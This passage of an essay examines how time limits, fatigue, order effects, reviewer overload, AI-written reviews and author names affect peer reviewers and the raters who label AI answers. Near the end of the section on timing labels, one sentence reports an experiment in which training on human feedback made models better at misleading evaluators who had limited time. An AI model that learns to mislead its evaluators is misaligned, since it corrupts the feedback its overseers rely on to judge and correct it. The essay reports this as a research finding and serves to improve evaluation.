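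In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times, and more than half of those thought the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week. Skipping keeps a rater from making a bad judgement, but it may also change the data by leaving the items that need the most time unlabelled or passing them to raters who are more willing to guess.

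These accounts come from workers on particular projects and are not a representative sample of the industry. The union and TechEquity found their respondents through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints may be more likely to reply. The respondents included content moderators and people who rate search results, as well as people who judge chatbot answers. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports a union organiser's estimate that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, so 160 people from 28 vendors are a small group.

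Google disputed part of Alba's story, including the claim that software automatically flagged workers who exceeded their time targets. It also said some raters were judging tone or presentation rather than accuracy. Google instructed raters judging helpfulness to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and said they did not need to check facts rigorously. Three minutes may be enough for that narrower job, but one example in the instructions concerned the right dose of a blood pressure drug, which few people could judge from memory.

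### Does more time make a better review?

The most direct evidence comes from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. In *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?*, Black, van Rooyen and colleagues (1998) studied 690 reviews of 345 manuscripts. Editors rated the quality of each review, as did many of the manuscripts' authors, and the researchers compared these ratings with the time reviewers spent. Quality rose with time up to three hours, but not beyond.

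These reviewers chose how long to take, so the result doesn't prove that a fourth hour is useless. The slowest reviewers may have had the hardest manuscripts or known the least about the subject, which could hide a benefit. Quality here means how good the report seemed to editors and authors, not whether its verdict was right. The three-hour figure comes from medical manuscripts, and raters presumably reach a similar plateau much sooner, but the workers' complaints suggest that on longer tasks the timer runs out before they reach it.

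Late reviews may also show the effects of haste. Cortes and Lawrence compared NeurIPS 2014 reviews submitted before the deadline with those submitted in the two weeks after it. They found that the late reviews were shorter, expressed less confidence and gave higher scores, with each difference around 5%. Confidence, for example, was about 0.1 lower on a five-point scale. These three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Scores for a paper's likely impact were also slightly higher, but that could have been chance.

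Haste would explain all of this, because a reviewer who reads quickly notices fewer faults, has less to write about and gives a higher score. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that the late reviewers may have been a little more rushed.

However, the late reviewers may have differed from the punctual ones to begin with. Someone who puts off a review may be less interested in the paper or less conscientious. The late group also included reviews that the organisers had assigned late, probably often to replace a reviewer who had dropped out. A replacement may know less about the topic and feel less confident for that reason. Lateness is also a poor guide to working time, because someone who missed the deadline may have spent longer on the paper than those who met it. Trials of payment or shorter deadlines have the same problem, because they change how much a review pays or when it is due but don't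 control how long reviewers work.

Comparing each reviewer's late reviews with their punctual ones could help separate haste from personality. Most reviewers had four papers, so some may have submitted both kinds, but Cortes and Lawrence compared only the averages for the two groups. They also could not tell whether late reviews made decisions less consistent. The correlation between the two committees' scores fell as late reviews came in and recovered during the discussion, but too few papers were duplicated to rule out chance.

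If haste makes raters more generous too, their rubric grades will overstate the quality of the model's work, but their choices between two answers should be largely unaffected.

The Norwegian data seem to support taking more time. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 6% less disagreement among in-depth reviews than among ordinary reviews by panel members. They conclude that reviewers' time and effort reduce disagreement more dependably than expertise does. But they classified a review as in-depth by the reviewer's role, not by time spent, and the funders didn't assign those roles at random.

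Their own estimates also complicate the conclusion. Outside experts counted as in-depth reviewers, but the increase in disagreement associated with expertise was larger than the decrease associated with depth. With the two effects combined, the experts disagreed about 10% more than panel members did, even though they were supposed to read more closely.

The way the study measures disagreement could also have produced a gap of this size. The researchers compare each score with an average that includes it, and in a smaller group each score pulls that average closer to itself, which reduces the measured disagreement. This effect alone would make a group of three show about 6% less disagreement than a group of four. The researchers' model doesn't include group size, so if in-depth reviewers worked in smaller groups than panel members, some or all of the difference could be an artefact of the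 measure.

### What reviewers miss with hours to spend

Reviewers can miss faults even when they have plenty of time. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

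Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) found much the same in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* They wrote a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The roughly 200 who responded identified about a third of the major errors, and 68% didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejecting the manuscript found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended accepting it.

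These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other eight. Neither trial varied the time available, so we can't tell how many more errors reviewers would have found with an extra hour. The trials do suggest that more time won't be enough if people don't know what to look for.

Raters may do better than this, because a wrong date in a short answer is easier to spot than a flaw in the design of a clinical trial. But overlooking a false statement always helps the answer that contains it. If many hurried raters overlook the same kinds of falsehood, their ratings will share a bias toward answers with those errors.

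### A simple model of speed and accuracy

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with evidence-accumulation models, the best known of which Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. In the simplest version, a rater starts out undecided between two answers and gathers small pieces of evidence while reading. On average each piece points slightly towards the better answer, but any single piece may mislead. Over t minutes the useful evidence grows in proportion to t. The errors partly cancel, so they grow only in proportion to the square root of t. If a timer then forces a choice, the rater picks whichever answer is ahead, and the chance of being right is:

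P(correct) = Φ(d√t)

Here d measures how informative each minute is, which is low when the two answers are similar in quality. Φ(x) is the chance that a random number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x. It is 50% when x is 0, and rises towards 100% as x grows.

Suppose a rater with ten minutes picks the better answer 80% of the time, which makes d about 0.27. The same rater would be right 68% of the time with three minutes, 72% with five, and 88% with 20. Each extra minute helps less than the one before, which fits the plateau that Black and colleagues found. Fraizer reports that one Google contractor expects 97% accuracy from its content moderators, which would take this rater 50 minutes per pair. Many moderation decisions are presumably much easier than this example, but the calculation shows how easily a high accuracy target can conflict with a short timer.

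A short time limit harms ratings most for pairs of medium difficulty. Raters can judge very easy pairs in seconds, and they would still be close to guessing on near ties after ten minutes.

If haste only adds random error, a developer can repair much of the damage cheaply. Three raters who each spend a third of the ten minutes and decide by majority vote would be right 77% of the time, compared with 80% for one rater who spends the full ten minutes. Both options take the same amount of paid time, so fast labels would be reasonable to buy.

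The argument fails if raters share a first impression. Suppose they can see a surface cue at once, meaning a feature such as length or tone that they use in place of quality. Let the cue count for as much as two minutes of careful reading. The formula becomes:

P(correct) = Φ(d(t ± 2)/√t)

The sign is plus when the cue favours the better answer and minus when it favours the worse one.

| Time limit | No surface cue | Cue favours the better answer | Cue favours the worse answer |
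|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% | 84% | 75% |
| 5 minutes | 72% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 minutes | 68% | 78% | 56% |

The cue makes a difference of 9 percentage points when raters have ten minutes and 22 when they have three, because they have less time to find evidence against their first impression. Voting also no longer corrects the errors. When the cue is misleading, three hurried raters voting together would reach the right verdict only 61% of the time, compared with 75% for one rater with ten minutes.

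The two-minute head start is an assumption for illustration, and real raters may rely on such cues more or less heavily. The model also leaves out the time raters need to read the answers. If reading takes two minutes, a three-minute limit leaves one minute to think.

### Timing the labels themselves

*Enhancing Preference-Based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an evidence-accumulation model to infer preferences from people's choices and how long they took to make them. Quicker choices suggest stronger preferences. In simulations based on three real datasets, including choices between snack foods, this method learned preferences faster than one that used the choices alone.

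That interpretation becomes risky when raters work against a timer. A rater who guesses to protect their pay also answers quickly, and the method could count the guess as a firm opinion.

Quick labels tend to come from easier pairs and different raters than slow ones, so comparing the two would not reveal what haste does. A better experiment would randomly assign raters to three minutes, ten minutes or no limit, and give them all the same pairs. If experts had already established which answers contained errors, the researchers could see how often hurried raters chose wrongly and whether they made the same mistakes. In one related experiment, training on human feedback made models better at misleading evaluators who had limited time, but the experiment compared models rather than time limits. Some platforms already record how long each task takes, as Salomons's account shows, so they would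 mainly need to add random assignment.

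## Does judgement get worse over a long run of items?

Judgements often shift over a long run of items, but they don't always get worse. The first few items score higher in some studies and lower in others, and the previous item can affect a score more than the number of items already judged. Researchers often suggest fatigue as the cause, usually without measuring how tired the raters were.

### Four explanations that are easy to confuse

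Fatigue makes judges perform worse as they do more work. Practice has the opposite effect, because people make more mistakes when they are new to a task. Contrast occurs when a judge compares an item with the one before it, so an average proposal seems poor after an excellent one. A shortage of judges can also lead to bad judgements, even if nobody gets worse during a session, because the work goes to people who are overcommitted or working outside their field.

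Each of these would leave a different pattern in the data:

| Explanation | Pattern to look for | Effect of a rest |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Errors increase with the number of items already judged | Errors fall again |
| Practice | Errors are most common at the start, then level off | Little change |
| Contrast | An item's score depends on the quality of the one before it | The effect weakens as the previous item fades from memory |
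| Too few judges | As submissions per judge rise, reviews get later, shorter or less expert, with no decline within a session | None, unless the load falls |

A simple model covers the three that operate within a session:

score = quality + b × (place in the queue) − c × (quality of the previous item) + error

The judge grows more generous over the session if b is positive and harsher if b is negative. The strength of the contrast is c. Fatigue makes the errors larger as the session continues, and practice makes them smaller.

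Many studies report only the change in average scores, which is weak evidence of fatigue on its own. A teacher who marks the fiftieth essay lower than the first may be too tired to see its merits, or may have become better at spotting faults. To find out whether errors have grown, researchers need a benchmark, such as a known right answer or the average score from many other judges. They also need to put the items in random order, because otherwise the later ones may simply be worse.

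### The influence of the previous item

*The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2021) covers 588 decisions, made on 16 meeting days between 2006 and 2008, by a five-person panel that allocated research money at a large professional services firm. The panel decided on each proposal before moving to the next. A secretary had grouped the proposals by field and then sorted them by surname or application number, in forward, reverse or random order, so which proposal came just before another was largely chance.

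A proposal that followed a funded one received about 23% less of the money it had asked for, or 55% less if it came late in a meeting. A proposal's place in the queue made no clear difference on its own, so the panel was not simply becoming less generous as the meeting went on.

Criscuolo and colleagues attribute the larger effect late in meetings to fatigue, reasoning that tired people rely more on mental shortcuts. They did not measure fatigue, and their estimates do not fit this explanation neatly. The gap widened over the course of a meeting because awards that followed an unfunded proposal rose, while awards that followed a funded one hardly changed. Before about the tenth proposal, the estimated effect was reversed, though that estimate is imprecise.

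Contrast probably doesn't explain the panel's behaviour either. It would mean that a stronger project hurt the one after it, but the researchers found the opposite when they estimated each project's quality from its application. They favour a version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people who have just approved something expect the next item to be worse. Two approvals in a row seemed to reduce the next award more than one did, although the evidence for this difference was statistically weak. The secretary had grouped proposals by field, so the panel may also have been reluctant to fund two similar projects in a row. The researchers adjusted for similarity, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

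A much larger study, *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024), found that the previous candidate's influence shrinks over a session. It used about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and about 8,000 for jobs at a consulting company. Both organisations assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots more or less at random. Grant candidates were 15% less likely to get a yes vote if the previous candidate had got one, and job candidates were 40% less likely.

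Grant interviewers saw twelve people over two days. The previous candidate's effect on the assessment of the next was about 10 percentage points near the start and about 3 points in the last three interviews. It roughly halved when at least an hour separated two interviews, and almost disappeared when a night did. If tiredness made people rely on the previous case, the effect should have grown. Radbruch and Schiprowski's explanation is that interviewers compare each candidate with those they can recall, and most easily recall recent or similar ones, so the latest candidate has less influence as they meet more people. Neither training nor experience in earlier years weakened the effect.

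Contrast matters a great deal to individual candidates, but it probably explains only a small part of why judges disagree. An extra yes vote for one of the people interviewed just before a candidate cut that candidate's final chance of a grant or a job by about 20%. A change in the previous candidate's quality had 25 to 45% as much influence as an equal change in the candidate's own, so c is between 0.25 and 0.45. Variance depends on the square of c, so contrast adds error variance equal to 6 to 20% of the variance in quality. If an interviewer's reliability were 0.34, the average for journal reviewers, total error variance would be nearly twice the variance in quality, and contrast would account for 3 to 10% of the error.

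Contrast effects, like other shifts in strictness, should matter mainly when raters score answers one at a time. The gambler's fallacy could still affect comparisons. After choosing the left-hand answer four times in a row, a rater may feel that the right-hand one is due. If the software places the answers at random, this would add random error to the preference labels without biasing them towards one kind of answer.

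### Do the first items get higher or lower scores?

In a test by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British company, ratings were least accurate at the start. About 150 people on an online research platform each rated 100 written answers from job applicants. They worked through four questions in turn, seeing the answers to each in random order. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each rating with the average rating for that answer. On the first question, the typical distance from the average fell by about 17% between the first answer and the last, as one would expect if people were learning the task.

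The first answer in a batch also scored higher, at 3.52 stars out of five compared with 3.35 overall. This happened with each new question, so people apparently had to adjust to each one. An average answer scored lower after an excellent one and higher after a poor one.

Among studies of order, this is one of the closest to AI rating, because online workers judged many short texts. However, the team reports the gain in accuracy only for the first question, so the result can't rule out tiredness by the fourth question. The team ran the test to check the design of a recruitment platform that its spin-out company sells.

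Reviewers of conference abstracts, by contrast, were harsher at first. In the Polish paper *Ewaluacja projektów i abstraktów* ("Evaluation of projects and abstracts"), Król and Kowalczyk (2014) analysed 673 abstracts for a public health conference. Each of the 33 reviewers judged about 61 of them. Abstracts among a reviewer's first fifteen averaged 5.81 out of 10, and later ones averaged 6.65.

Król and Kowalczyk suggest that reviewers may start with an ideal abstract in mind and lower their expectations once they see the actual submissions, or that they may get tired. Scores stopped rising after about fifteen abstracts, which fits the first explanation better, since fatigue should keep building up. The gap of 0.84 points is probably too large, because the researchers chose fifteen as the dividing line after finding that it fitted the data best. Even with their better-fitting curve, an abstract's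 place in the queue explained only about 5% of the variation in scores.

*Ensuring Sustainable Evaluation* (Wieczorkowska and Kowalczyk, 2021) reports an experiment in which 86 students each rated 15 abstracts. Good abstracts scored lower when they came early than when they came later, and poor ones scored higher. The students avoided the ends of the scale at first, presumably because they didn't yet know how good or bad the abstracts would get. A break halfway through made no detectable difference, but it gave the students little rest because they spent it rating conference logos.

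If raters are cautious about giving extreme scores at first, their early scores would be lower when most items are good and higher when most are poor. This can explain the low early scores at the public health conference, where the average score was well above the middle of the scale. The average was also above the middle in the Behavioural Insights Team's result, but the first answers scored higher, which this caution can't explain.

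*Good to Go First* also found a harsh start. It studied written proposals to an innovation fund in Beijing, which it describes as assigning evaluators more or less at random. According to HKU Business School, Jiang Bian, Yanbo Wang and two colleagues found that candidates who go first are often judged more harshly, especially when the criteria are strict and the evaluators don't know how good the candidates will be. This again suggests that evaluators take time to settle on a standard.

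University marking drifts in the other direction, with later work scoring lower. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) analysed records from the University of Michigan's marking software, with about 10 million in the main sample. Work that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces. The comments on it were also more negative and less polite, and more students asked for a new mark.

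The extra complaints suggest that late marks were less accurate as well as lower, but the link between late marking and complaints could come from how Pei and colleagues ordered the work. They sorted it by when each mark was last changed, so work whose mark was changed after a complaint would move towards the end.

Comparing students by surname avoids this problem, because the software lists them alphabetically and many graders follow the list. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024) reports that students near the start of the alphabet gained 0.3 points out of 100 compared with random order, while those near the end lost 0.3. The gap reversed among the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A. This is good evidence that being marked late lowers a mark, though by less than the first comparison suggests. Pei suspects fatigue, but the graders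 may also have become irritable or better at noticing mistakes.

A similar drift among AI raters would mostly affect rubric grades. Suppose a developer has raters grade the old model's answers in the morning and the new model's in the afternoon. If the raters grow stricter during the day, the new model will look worse than it is. Mixing the two models' answers in random order would remove this bias.

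### Parole decisions and decision fatigue

The best-known evidence that decisions deteriorate comes from a 2011 analysis by Shai Danziger and colleagues of 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges in Israel. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The idea that making decisions wears people out became widely known as decision fatigue. Criscuolo and colleagues cite the study to support their own explanation.

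That same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win parole, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for this. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show how much of the drop could come from planning. Favourable rulings took longer, so if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break, the last cases would mostly be refusals even if the judges never tired.

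The underlying theory, that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use, has also done badly in larger tests. Two replication projects, one with 23 laboratories in 2016 and one with 36 in 2021, found effects close to zero. *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (2025) looked for decision fatigue in nurses who assess callers to a Swedish telephone health service and, using an analysis fixed in advance, found no sign of it.

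These tests make it unlikely that a few hours of ordinary judging cause a drop anywhere near as large as the one in the parole study. But the nurses' result may not apply to someone like Katya, the Mercor contractor who worked until she could no longer stay awake.

### Labelling over weeks and months

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent report of a decline among people who label data. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After training, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May.

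Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This measure assumes that people choosing at random would use all five labels equally often and so agree 20% of the time. The students therefore agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and about 68% in the last. If they used the labels in the same proportions as the finished dataset, Cohen's kappa would have fallen from roughly 0.90 to 0.48.

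Runs of identical labels also grew longer. The average run was 1.4 to 1.5 labels in training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as consistent with "autopilot" labelling, in which a tired person repeats a label without thinking.

Longer runs can also have an innocent cause. If tweets come in random order, the average run depends only on how common each label is:

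average run = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which would give an average run of 1.6 identical labels by chance. A batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets would give 1.85. The late batches may therefore have longer runs because their tweets were more alike, or because the students had started calling more of them neutral.

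The typical gap between the students' labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. But agreement stayed steady while they were speeding up the most and fell later, when their pace had levelled off. Haste is therefore not an obvious explanation. Exhaustion from the labelling isn't either, since 500 tweets at nine seconds each take only 75 minutes.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The students officially worked independently, but those labelling the same tweets in the same minute may have been sitting together and discussing them. If so, part of the decline could come from working apart in the later batches. Those batches also coincided with tests and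 assignment deadlines, which may have distracted the students or cut into their sleep. With only three people and no random assignment, the study cannot separate these possibilities.

An older and much larger study found no decline. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2017), Kenji Hata and colleagues analysed nine million image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker's quality stayed very stable over weeks and months, and the researchers could predict it from the worker's first five tasks.

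These workers could stop whenever they liked, so people who were getting tired or bored may have left before their work suffered. Raters with a shift to finish or a weekly batch to deliver are less free to stop. Describing images also requires less judgement than comparing two long answers. Still, the study shows that doing the same task thousands of times doesn't necessarily make people careless.

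A developer could test its own raters cheaply by adding pairs with known answers at random points in a shift. If raters got more of these pairs wrong in the sixth hour than in the second, and recovered after a break, fatigue would be the likely cause. The developer should also check whether the wrong choices increasingly shared a feature, such as length.

### Too many papers for too few reviewers

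A reviewing system can get worse even if no reviewer tires during a session. Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed 120 reviewers for *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026). Two-thirds called their load high or very high, and the average respondent wrote an estimated 25 to 32 reviews in the past year. At five hours each, which is typical for a journal manuscript, those reviews would take three to four full working weeks.

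Of the 120, 110 named a high workload and too many urgent tasks when asked what most often prevented better reviews. More than half also said they received papers too far from their expertise. An editor turned down by several specialists may have to settle for someone who knows less, and that person's review may be worse even if they are well rested.

Overloaded reviewers cope in several ways. Most respondents had declined invitations from journals, many of them three or more times in a year, but they seldom turned down conferences, where serving on the committee is more visible. 82 respondents complained that other people's reviews were often shallow or very short, and 27 that they came late. Respondents may be flattering themselves somewhat, because 103 rated their own reviews as high or very high quality. People with strong feelings about reviewing were probably also more likely to answer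 the survey.

At NeurIPS, the load per reviewer has stayed at about four papers. The conference received about 21,600 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2021, but it also recruited about 20,000 reviewers. This figure doesn't include reviewers' other commitments, though. In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey, 36 people had written at least 25 conference reviews in a year. Rapid recruitment may also bring in less experienced reviewers.

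None of these studies randomised the number of papers per reviewer. The survey asked people to describe their own load, and the NeurIPS experiments varied only which papers got a second committee. Comparing busy reviewers with others would mislead, because organisers may give the most papers to the people they trust most. A conference could learn more by randomly assigning some volunteers two papers and others six, then having editors judge the reviews without knowing each reviewer's load. Until someone does this, the evidence that heavier loads make individual reviews worse will come mainly from reviewers' own accounts.

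### Reviews and labels written by AI

Some overloaded reviewers now use a language model for part of the work. In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey, 50 of the 120 respondents had used one. Most wanted help with presentation or a more polite tone, but 11 had a model summarise the paper, four asked it for a list of problems, and one had it draft the whole review. The true number may be higher, since many publishers and conferences forbid reviewers from putting confidential manuscripts into public chatbots.

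Estimates from the text of reviews are higher. Bogner and Verdecchia cite an analysis that found language models had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at major machine learning conferences. Such text was more common among reviewers who reported low confidence and submitted close to the deadline. Reviewers who submitted late at NeurIPS in 2014, long before ChatGPT, were also less confident, so hurried reviewers may now be using AI for work they used to do briefly themselves.

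For the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, the AI-detection company Pangram classed about 21% of roughly 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-written. The estimate depends on Pangram's own software. It isn't directly comparable with the earlier range, which measured the share of text, rather than of whole reviews, that AI had written or changed.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid crowd workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and text, they estimated that 33 to 46% had used a language model. The experiment involved only 44 people, and the share may be quite different today. The task was also a writing task, where copying from a chatbot saves the most effort.

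A preference label is only a choice between A and B, so it contains no prose that an AI-text detector could check. If raters ask a chatbot which answer is better, the developer pays for human judgement but unknowingly gets AI feedback. Agreement between raters would probably rise, and the developer could mistake that for an improvement.

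## Do names and topics sway reviewers, and is there an equivalent for raters?

A famous author's name can make reviewers likely to accept a paper they would probably have rejected, but in trials covering hundreds of papers, names matter much less than ordinary disagreement between reviewers. A proposal's topic seems to sway reviewers less than funding statistics suggest. Raters of AI answers usually can't see who or what wrote an answer, so names can rarely influence them. Some raters, though, have to judge subjects they don't understand.

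### The same paper under different names

In a 1982 test, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published articles by researchers at prestigious American departments. They replaced the names of the researchers and institutions with others, such as the made-up Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

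Peters and Ceci concluded that reviewers were biased against unknown authors and institutions. Garfield, in *Refereeing and Peer Review, Part 1*, reports that many of the commentaries published with their article pointed out flaws in it. One problem is that nobody resubmitted articles under their original names for comparison, and some of those would have failed a second review too.

Agreement figures for peer review can be used to estimate how many of the nine articles the journals would have accepted again without bias. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If their decisions were as repeatable as those at NeurIPS, they would have accepted about four. With the lower agreement typical of single journal reviewers, they would have accepted three. Under these assumptions, the chance of their accepting one or none is between 3% and 14%, so the result suggests bias but could be due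 to chance.

The substitute institutions also differed in prestige. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong asked nine colleagues to pick the most prestigious of the six that Peters and Ceci used, and eight chose the University of North Dakota.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran a much better controlled test. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. These are the verdicts of the 313 reviewers whose invitations had not named an author:

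| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had read the same paper.

Adding more reviewers would not remove this shared bias. If three such reviewers voted independently and the majority decided, they would reject the paper 72% of the time under Inoua's name and 13% under Smith's. The gap would grow from 42 percentage points to 59.

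In normal single-blind review, the invitation often names the author. When it named Smith, 39% of those who replied agreed to review, compared with 29% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed to review Inoua's paper were also more lenient than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. With these reviewers, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

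The study used only one paper and compared two names at opposite extremes. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, so the effect of a moderately well-known name is probably much smaller.

### What hiding the names changes

In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are but authors don't know who the reviewers are; in double-blind review, neither side knows. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared the two on 500 papers at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into a single-blind group and a double-blind group, and assigned each paper two reviewers from each.

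Seeing authors' names multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend a paper by 1.63 if it had a famous author, 1.58 if it came from a top university, and 2.10 if it came from one of four large technology companies. For an otherwise average paper, this would raise the chance of a positive verdict from about 14% to 21% with a famous author, or to 25% with an author from one of the companies. Names changed which papers reviewers favoured, but reviewers who saw them gave similar scores overall and wrote reviews of the same length as those who didn't.

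Some of the difference in scores between the two groups may come from who reviewed which paper. Reviewers could bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw authors' names bid for fewer, 19.9 on average compared with 24.9, and favoured papers from top universities and companies.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) raises a more technical objection, that errors in measuring quality can make this kind of test find bias where there is none. Suppose famous authors do write better papers. Tomkins and colleagues controlled for quality using the average of two blinded reviewers' scores, but that average is rough and captures only part of the true difference. The rest can then appear in the model as an effect of fame, even if reviewers ignored the names.

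This problem is more serious the better the famous authors' papers were than the rest. The scores of two blinded reviewers correlated at 0.38, which gives their average a reliability of 0.55. With that reliability, measurement error could produce the entire fame effect if blinded reviewers scored famous authors' papers about 0.75 standard deviations above the rest. The company effect would require a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations, which seems less likely.

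Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, compared the two systems on 530 abstracts of about 600 words, submitted to a conference on judgement and decision making. Each abstract got at least three reviews of each kind, and Boudreau reports that the 112 reviewers rated about 31 abstracts apiece. This is closer to AI rating than a journal review is, in both text length and number of items.

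Names had modest effects. When reviewers could see them, scores rose by 0.19 standard deviations for each step up in the coauthors' average academic rank, and Asian first authors scored 0.17 lower than white ones. Blinding largely removed the seniority effect and reduced the disadvantage for Asian authors, but it didn't help every group that might be expected to benefit. First authors who were PhD students did better when reviewers could see their names, and male first authors scored slightly higher whether or not names were visible, especially under double-blind review.

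Blinding did not make the scores more reliable or better at predicting results. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under blinded and unblinded review, mostly because reviewers disagreed so much with one another. In UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), Pleskac calls the variability between reviewers "by far the biggest effect we measured". Both sets of scores predicted eventual publication about equally well. For the 108 submissions accepted as talks, neither set predicted the talk's quality, audience size or number of questions.

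This is evidence that names don't help reviewers recognise good work. If they did, the reviewers who saw them should have made better predictions. It isn't conclusive, because the accepted talks had all scored well, which makes differences between them hard to predict.

Older trials disagree on whether blinding makes reviewers stricter. Boudreau describes an experiment by Rebecca Blank at the *American Economic Review*, which randomly assigned about 1,500 manuscripts to single-blind or double-blind review. The journal accepted 14.1% of manuscripts under single-blind review and 10.6% under double-blind review. Authors from the top five departments did about equally well either way. Acceptance rates fell most for authors at departments ranked just below the top or in the middle, at foreign institutions, and at organizations other than universities. But in the *BMJ* trial with eight planted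 weaknesses, blinding roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, without changing how many weaknesses they found. That trial used a single paper, so its result may depend on how reviewers felt about that paper's authors.

Blinding can also reduce agreement. Information Matters' *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* (2022) reports that blinding lowered the scores of the most-cited third of research groups, had little effect on which papers were accepted, and made reviewers agree less. If names give reviewers a shared reason to like a paper, hiding them will reduce agreement even if nobody's judgement gets worse.

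Blinded reviewers can sometimes work out who wrote a paper. About 46% did so in Blank's experiment and 26% in the *BMJ* trial. One compromise is to reveal the names only after reviewers have submitted a first review, as did the theoretical computer science conference studied in *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023). Reviewers could then change their scores, but did so in only 32 of 451 reviews, and the changes had no clear connection with the rank of the authors' institutions. Perhaps names matter less once a reviewer has formed an opinion. The reviewers also knew that the organisers would analyse any changes, which may have made them reluctant to favour a famous author.

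### Do reviewers prefer some topics?

In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (2019), Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues used software to sort 157,549 applications for the main NIH research grant into 150 topics. Success rates ranged from 7.5% for a topic on fertility and the ovary to 28.7% for one on smell. Black scientists won awards for 10.7% of their applications, compared with 17.7% for white scientists. Black scientists also more often proposed topics with low success rates, and topic choice accounted for over 20% of the funding gap.

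Those topics may have fared worse because of which NIH institutes handled them, rather than because reviewers disliked them. Each institute has its own budget and makes the final funding decisions. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, reanalysed the data on 96,697 first-time applications. The child health institute, which handles much of the research on fertility, funded 6.2% of its applications. The institute for deafness and communication disorders, which also covers smell, funded 12.3%.

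Lauer and colleagues found that reviewers rated the 15 topics that accounted for half of Black scientists' applications much like other topics. Reviewers chose 47.2% of applications on these topics for discussion, compared with 45.8% on other topics. The median scores were 40 and 39, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). Applications on these topics were less likely to get funding, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each institute's success rate. Reviewers may still favour other topics, but much of the variation in scores between topics looked like chance, because many topics had few applications.

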